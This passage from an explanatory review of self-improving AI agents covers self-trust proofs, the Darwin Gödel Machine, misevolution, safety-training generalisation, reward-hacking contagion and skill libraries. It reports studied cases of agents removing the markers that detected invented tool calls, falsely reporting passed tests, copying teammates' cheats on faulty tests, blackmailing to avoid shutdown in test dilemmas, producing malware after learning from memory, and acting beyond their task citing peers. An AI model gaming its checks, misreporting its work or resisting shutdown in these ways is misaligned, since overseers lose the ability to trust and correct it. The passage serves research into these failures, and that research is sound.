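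The paper tests this on the statement "my future probability for this statement will be below 50%", which causes trouble for exact self-trust. If the inductor assumes that its future probability will be exactly 50%, the statement must be false, so it assigns a very low probability. If it assumes only that its future probability will be extremely close to 50%, it assigns about 50%. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, the inductor trusts its future beliefs only when it looks at them with limited precision, which is enough to avoid the contradiction.

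The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the known algorithm needs far too much computation for practical use. The guarantee also concerns beliefs and does not determine which rewrites the agent should make. Even if an agent approved each rewrite with 99% confidence, the small risks would add up over many rewrites.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider how agents act. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong did not show that any such agent tiles. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility and use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. These results are about idealised agents, and nobody has yet turned them into a test that a working program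 could apply to its next version.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that programs that estimate quantities from incomplete arguments might also be able to trust themselves, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to them. The paper does not develop the idea further, because nobody yet knows how such an estimator would work.

### Changes that spoil later learning

A change that provably helps an agent now may still leave it unable to learn later. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied agents that make a change whenever they can prove that it immediately raises their utility. Such a change may allow the agent to use more complicated predictors that fit its data better. If these changes continue, the agent may become able to fit any data, including random noise.

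Suppose the hospital robot is learning to predict from the time of day whether the lift is busy. The lift is normally busy in the morning and free in the afternoon, but one time in five, at random, the reverse is true. The robot has ten records, spaced evenly through the day. By chance, the two exceptions are the first record, when the lift was free, and the last, when it was busy.

The robot predicts "busy" where a polynomial is positive and "free" where it is negative. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so degree 1 allows one switch between busy and free, degree 2 allows two, and so on. The robot may raise the degree by one whenever this lets it fit its records better. If it places each switch halfway between two records, these are the results:

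| Degree | Wrong on the ten records | Wrong on future trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 0 | 32% |

Each change improves the robot's score on its records but makes its predictions worse. After memorising an exception, the robot predicts the unusual outcome for a tenth of the day, and during that time it will be wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%.

More data would not help if the robot could keep raising the degree. Among 1,000 records, about 200 would be exceptions, and a robot that raised the degree until it fitted every record would again be wrong on about 32% of future trips. If the robot had to keep the degree at 1, more records would help it find the true switch at noon, and its error would approach 20%, the lowest possible.

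Wang and colleagues made this precise with the VC dimension, which Plaut and colleagues had used to measure how simple a class of policies is. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, the VC dimension is d + 1. Wang and colleagues' "reachable" family contains every predictor the agent could arrive at by following its own rule for changing itself. They proved that general guarantees still hold if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. A general guarantee means that some fixed number of examples is enough to get close, with high probability, to the best predictor in the family, whatever process produces the examples.

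The limit has to apply to the whole family of classes the agent can reach. An agent that uses only one predictor at a time but can switch to any other can still fit anything, even though each class it uses contains a single predictor and so has a VC dimension of 0. Changing only how the agent searches for a predictor does not affect the result, since it adds no new predictors.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. The new predictor's error on separate validation examples must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the old one's, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The new predictor must also belong to a family of predictors, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. So if the error starts at 40%, the best possible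 error is 20% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

The same validation examples can be used for any number of changes, because ε covers every predictor in the family at once. But keeping ε small requires a lot of data. Leaving out a constant factor, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n) for n examples and a probability of error δ. With K = 4 and δ = 5%, 700 examples give an ε of 10 percentage points, so a change has to look better by 20 points plus τ. With 70,000 examples, the threshold falls to 2 points plus τ.

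An agent with an unbounded family can still learn well in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often predict well despite having far more capacity than such guarantees allow. Their proof that an agent will exceed every limit on its capacity also assumes a utility function that rewards capacity itself. The result does not refute Schmidhuber's theorem, because their agent considers only immediate utility. A Gödel machine whose axioms were good enough to predict the robot's future mistakes would count them against the higher degree.

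*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training. People correct an AI system with a finite number of signals, such as ratings of its answers or a written list of principles. If the system has expanded what it can represent without limit, it may obey each correction in the case where it was given without generalising to other cases, as the robot does with its exceptions. The argument shows this is possible in principle but does not measure how often it happens.

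The two gates also need protection. An agent that would gain utility from a change has a reason to weaken a gate that blocks it. Wang and colleagues therefore require each gate to be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or subject to a further gate that preserves the same limit. They do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting the last gate in such a chain.

### Benchmarks instead of proofs

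Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing: their system rewrites its own code and then tries the result on programming tasks. Nobody can derive from axioms whether extra tools will help a coding agent, for example, since that depends on how its language model was trained.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The language model stays fixed, and only the code around it changes. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate language model reads the logs of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent then makes that change in a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

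The system chooses parents at random, with weights that favour high scores and few offspring:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets about 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to choose it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace a single piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

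One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler versions, which cost about $10,000 each. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in the agents did not improve the process of changing them, and gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made further progress harder. Both produced worse agents than the full system.

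The Polyglot score rose by 24 percentage points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks used during the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The search had probably favoured an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks. Still, most of the improvement was real. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, which had not been used to develop it. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. The best Polyglot agent improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

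The archive keeps agents that score lower than their parents, whereas a gate like COMPOSER's accepts only improvements. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two such lower-scoring agents, so such a gate would have cut off this line. Keeping a worse agent in an archive does no harm as long as nobody uses it for real work. Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. A higher final score does not guarantee that the new agent solves every task the old one did, so anyone who depends on particular tasks would have to check them separately.

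### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes made up the output of a tool it had not run. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had invented the call. Each agent tried three tasks and received a score of up to 2, with higher scores for fewer invented tool calls and more real ones.

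Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting claims about tools that the agent had not used. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by removing the code that inserted the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The detector could then no longer catch the model inventing tool results.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and such cheating was more frequent when they left it visible. They noticed this case by reading the change, which was short. In the main experiments, they looked through the logs and changes for solutions tailored to the benchmark's hidden tests and found none.

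This small system had the weakness that Wang and colleagues describe, though it had no intention to deceive. Because the agent could change the part of the program that produced the evidence, changing the evidence was easier than solving the problem. A statistical test would not have helped, because the score really did rise. A Gödel machine that used this score as its utility function could have proved that the same change was an improvement, and then made it.

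### Successors in 2026

Later systems have changed how they choose which agents to modify and how much of itself an agent may edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants instead of its own score. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks and its best descendant solves 45%, while another solves 35% and its best descendant solves 55%. The second agent is the better starting point for further changes, although it solves fewer tasks itself.

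This comes closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which also values a rewrite by everything it leads to. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of each agent's line would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has tested so far. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share what they have learned, so a discovery in one line can help the others.

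The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at changing itself. This makes sense for coding tasks, but getting better at judging essays, for example, does not make an agent a better programmer. *Hyperagents* (2026) therefore puts the part that performs the task and the part that writes new agents into one program, and lets the agent edit both. The agent can then improve its method of improvement, as Schmidhuber intended, but without a proof that the new method is better.

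The more of itself an agent can edit, the more it matters whether it can also edit the test that judges its changes. The original Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents and maintained its archive, and Zhang and colleagues left lifting this restriction to future work. For later systems, they suggest keeping one part of the agent unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and halt the rest. Such an agent could not rewrite all of itself, and its designers would have to get the fixed part right the first time.

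## Language-model agents that learn from their own experience

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model and left the model itself alone. Other agents built on language models learn by keeping notes, saving useful scripts or training on their own attempts. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, sort what such an agent can change into four parts:

- its weights, the numbers inside the language model that training adjusts
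- its memory, a store of past attempts or lessons that the agent reads before a new task
- its tools, programs that it writes or downloads and then reuses
- its workflow, the sequence of steps and model calls with which it handles a task

A hospital's scheduling assistant, for example, could retrain on its own successful schedules, record that the pharmacy answers faster before ten o'clock, save a script that looks up lift times, or start writing three drafts of every schedule and keeping the best one.

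Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for learning that leads an agent into harmful behaviour without anyone attacking the agent or meaning to corrupt it. They looked for it in all four parts, using models that were current in 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the percentages describe the agents of that year.

### A coding agent that stopped refusing

SE-Agent is a coding agent that writes down strategies drawn from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it with Alibaba's large model Qwen3-Coder-480B on software problems from SWE-bench for three rounds. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, once without those strategies and once with them.

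Without the strategies, the agent refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%) and produced the harmful code for one (0.6%). With the strategies, it refused 87 (54.4%) and produced the harmful code for 33 (20.6%). For the other 40, it neither refused nor produced the harmful code.

The model's weights were the same in both tests, and the strategies came from repairing ordinary software. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without checking whether it fits the current case. If a coding agent's notes only cover how to complete coding tasks, it may treat a request for malware as another task to complete.

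The strategies also raised the agent's solve rate on 50 SWE-bench problems from 46% to 60%. A gate like COMPOSER's, which checks only whether performance improves, could easily have accepted them.

Because the weights did not change, deleting the notes would restore the agent's original caution. A designer could also keep the notes but have the model decide whether to accept a request before reading them. The agent would then have refused about as many of these 160 requests as it did originally. This would not help when an innocent request leads to a harmful answer.

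### Copying whatever earned good ratings

Shao and colleagues studied such answers in 40 cases they wrote by hand, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a memory of earlier actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, advice to go to the emergency room had earned low ratings and reassurance had earned high ones. The new patient had been shot in the chest. An agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. One running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 told the patient to call an ambulance and explained that the old ratings probably came from cases that were not emergencies.

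None of the seven models acted unsafely when it had no memory to read. With the memory, the average rate of unsafe actions was 71.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most unsafe answers, 39 out of 40 in one run, and GPT-5 gave the fewest, 14.

Shao and colleagues think that high stakes remind a model of its safety training. Their finance results support this, with about 31% of answers in that run unsafe, compared with 90% in customer service. But 71% of answers in medicine were unsafe, not far below the 80% in sales, so high stakes alone do not explain the difference. The researchers also built the memories so that past ratings were misleading. The experiment therefore shows what misleading ratings can do to an agent, but not how often real ratings are misleading.

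A simulation suggests how the habit could start without such help. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer-service requests and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed steady until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds earn good ratings. Ten questions make a coarse test, but the log shows the event behind the change, and a safety check in round 50 would not have warned of it.

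### Harmless training data

Self-training changes the model's weights, so deleting a few notes cannot undo it. In Absolute Zero, one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers by running the code. Shao and colleagues compared four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family before and after this training. They also tested a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model that had trained on planning tasks in artificial environments. All five models became less safe on the tests they were given.

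To see when this happened, the researchers repeated the training for two of the Qwen models and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over the 200 steps, with no sudden collapse like the one in the refund simulation.

The problems and solutions were all about coding, and the researchers found nothing explicitly harmful among them. They then trained a fresh copy of one model to imitate the correct solutions, without the trial and error. It gave safe answers to 52.25% of harmful requests, compared with 63.5% for the version that had learned by trial and error, so the decline does not depend on the unusual training method. Shao and colleagues attribute the decline to the pressure to get better at the task, which can overwrite shallow safety training. That is plausible, but both versions were under this pressure, so we cannot tell from comparing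 them how much of the decline it caused.

Two of the four Qwen models were base models, which developers release before the usual safety training, so they had less of it to lose. The Llama model had received that training and still became less safe. So did a third system, SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks it recently failed. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before practising, but afterwards it followed such instructions and clicked on phishing links. Its success rate on tasks in the VSCode editor meanwhile rose from 13.0% to 40.5%.

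### Tools and workflows

Agents can also store a mistake in a tool and repeat it later. One test used 25 pairs of tasks, in which the first task gave the agent a reason to write a tool and the second was a similar task with a security risk. For instance, an agent might write a program to unpack archives and then use it on an archive built to overwrite files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This figure doesn't show how often the same models would have written insecure code from scratch, so it is unclear how much reusing tools contributed.

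Tools from the internet posed a greater risk. The researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects 371 times and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time, and GPT-4o refused once. The agents had this weakness before they learned anything, but an agent that looks for new tools will encounter malicious code more often.

In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding agent to raise its score on programming exercises. The final workflow asked the model for three solutions and then had it pick one. Accuracy on the exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Nothing in the new workflow looked suspicious, but the selection step tended to pick detailed answers. If one draft contained working malware and another only printed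 a message pretending to be malware, the agent could return the working malware.

### What the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to make its own decision. They also added an instruction to the workflow to avoid unsafe solutions when choosing among the drafts.

| Part that learned | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
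|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory (40 written cases) | unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies restored between a fifth and two fifths of the lost safety and had little downside. SE-Agent still solved 60% of its SWE-bench problems with the extra instruction. A short round of safety training on 1,000 examples raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. A warning about unsafe projects worked better against malicious tools. It raised the best model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%, though the model still accepted almost a third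 of the malicious projects.

Somebody had to notice that the selection step was the problem before they could add the instruction to the workflow, and that step did not exist before AFlow started. Shao and colleagues recommend that an agent's designers run safety tests on every changed part before it goes into use, log each change, and keep earlier versions so that they can go back to one that passed. These measures don't depend on guessing where the trouble will appear. Gordon's agents use the same generate-and-check routine, but with a model checker instead of a sample of test questions.

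### Whether safety training carries over

Deeper safety training might survive more learning. Anthropic worked on this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model finds out that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that had not been trained on text about the test.

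Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas very similar to the test reduced its misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI refused, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Another training set contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These look much less like the test, because the AI has nothing to gain and takes no action. They worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did best on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas had improved the test score but not the audit result, which makes a dangerous model harder to detect.

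The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct stayed at 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether such gains last. They trained copies of a smaller model on documents about those principles, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The copies stayed ahead of one that had not been trained on the documents. This is encouraging for agents that keep learning, but the reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless, so the result does not show that the gains would survive 200 steps of training only on coding problems. The researchers say they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

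Seven months later, Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues' most obvious method also generalised poorly, but they give different weight to the methods that worked.

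Bad habits are just as hard to predict. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe a 2025 Anthropic experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated ones. In August 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a Claude model on its worst-designed graded tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated on other graded tasks. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot, except when it was told that it would be graded and could see the grader, so an ordinary safety test without a grader would have found nothing wrong with it.

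### Learning to cheat from a teammate

Agents that share a record of their work can learn from one another's experience as well as their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a problem they could not solve, so an agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

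Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

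In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This result covers one model on one kind of task, and Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

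A teammate's cheat gives an agent both a working method and a sign that the method is allowed. The sign matters, because agents copied the same code far less often when the record marked it as rejected or left it unmarked. The method matters too. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat and the record showed this, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one. The acceptance gates described earlier drop a change that fails, but here the failed change stayed in the record, where other agents could still read and learn from it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop this.

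Adding a line about an audit that had later overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked well if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a message from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another test, a second warning reduced it from 12 of 80 to 2. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

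The lesson carried over mainly when the agent stayed in the same conversation. When agents moved on to a new problem in that conversation, with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting each task in a new conversation would therefore remove most of the effect, along with any useful lessons that the notes left out.

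Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Over four rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the other agents. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

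There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, an agent noted that its next action was outside its task, then gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of this influence is unclear. The agents that found the message board where others discussed ways to cheat were probably already looking for them, so some might have cheated anyway.

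### Libraries that grow

An agent can get worse at its job even if it learns nothing harmful. Many language-model agents save what they learn as skills, which are short instructions or programs for a type of task. As skills accumulate, the agent faces a version of PRODIGY's utility problem.

Library growth causes a different problem here than in PRODIGY, which tested its rules over and over during a search. A language-model agent typically reads only the few library entries that seem most relevant. If it reads five, the reading takes no longer with 5,000 skills in the library than with 50. But in the larger library, more skills will look relevant but be wrong for the task. *SkillForge* (2026) describes this decline: the agent receives noisier advice, outdated skills displace good ones, and many entries no longer suit what the model can do. Growth therefore harms the agent's success rate more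 directly than its speed, although searching a very large library also takes time.

*SkillOps* (2026) reports the success rates of several agents as their library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills. The rate fell from 42.7% to 35.9% with one method of choosing skills, rose from 42.7% to 49.0% with another, and barely changed with a third, going from 51.0% to 52.4%. In the paper's main setting, larger libraries also contained a larger share of faulty skills, so size may not have caused the fall. Whatever the cause, a large library does not have to hurt an agent that chooses well from it.

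How well an agent manages its skill library depends on the model. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compared GPT-4o (2024) with the much newer GPT-5.3-Codex in five domains. GPT-4o accumulated narrow skills and seldom reused them. GPT-5.3-Codex kept fewer skills and used them more often, apparently because it merged what it had learned from several tasks. Part of the problem may therefore shrink as models improve.

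Agents recover less easily from errors they make early. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that a wrong skill learned near the start can keep lowering performance on later tasks. Blackbox's learned rules had a similar effect when the planner used them after too few examples. *SkillFlow* also found that small libraries of well-revised skills work better than large collections of separate ones.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, warns that a skill library can improve results overall and still cause failures in attempts that would have succeeded without it. The condition S₀ ⊆ S₁ rules out such failures. The review also notes that some systems never remove skills. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, has no step for deleting or retiring them.

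### Testing skills, and hiding them

A skill can be tested by running the agent with and without it. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) extends this test to whole libraries of skills. Its method, Assay, hides random selections of skills while the agent works on a separate set of tasks, and estimates from the results how much each skill helps or harms. In one case, an agent had to respect a size limit and failed without any skills. It did worse with its full library because two irrelevant skills distracted it, including one for checking that music was playing on Spotify. When Assay hid those two skills, the agent succeeded.

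Most of Assay's benefit came from hiding skills for particular tasks, and less from deleting them altogether. An invented example shows why. Suppose half of a hospital assistant's deliveries are at night, and it has learned to send robots along the back corridor:

| | Night deliveries on time | Day deliveries on time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| With the skill | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
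| Skill hidden by day | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Judging the skill by its average effect would mean keeping it, which would make day deliveries worse. Deleting the skill would lose the improvement at night. Hiding it during the day avoids both problems, if the assistant can correctly predict which tasks the skill will harm.

Tests of this kind can mislead when the difference is small. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time without a skill and 96% with it, and on another type of task 5% without and 6% with. In the first case the agent no longer needs the skill, but in the second the skill doesn't work yet and may need rewriting. A rule that retires every skill with a gain of less than 10 percentage points would retire it in both cases. *Beyond Gain* (2026) examines such rules on four models and gives an example of a skill that a rule based on the level of success instead would retire for some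 models and keep for others. Public collections now hold around 100,000 skills for anyone's agent to use, so deleting a skill because one model no longer needs it may take it away from another that still does.

Several systems published in October 2026 combine these ideas. SkillForge tries out each new skill, then promotes the useful ones, has a language model rewrite the doubtful ones and retires the rest. *SELM* (2026) measures how useful each skill is and uses this to choose skills for a task and to decide which to remove. It reports better results than other methods in most settings on four sets of tasks.

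*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses more on what happens after a wrong decision. Its system caps the size of the library to limit the work of searching it, and protects new skills from removal until there is enough evidence about them. It retires a skill once the model has absorbed it into its weights. If the model later forgets the skill, the resulting failures can lead the agent to write it again. The agent fails some tasks in the meantime, much as Soar had to repeat a search after deleting a chunk.

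The system permanently removes skills it classifies as harmful and rejects any new skill that closely resembles one of them, which stops the agent from relearning the same mistake. If the classification was wrong, or right only for an earlier version of the model, the agent can never learn that skill or its close variants.
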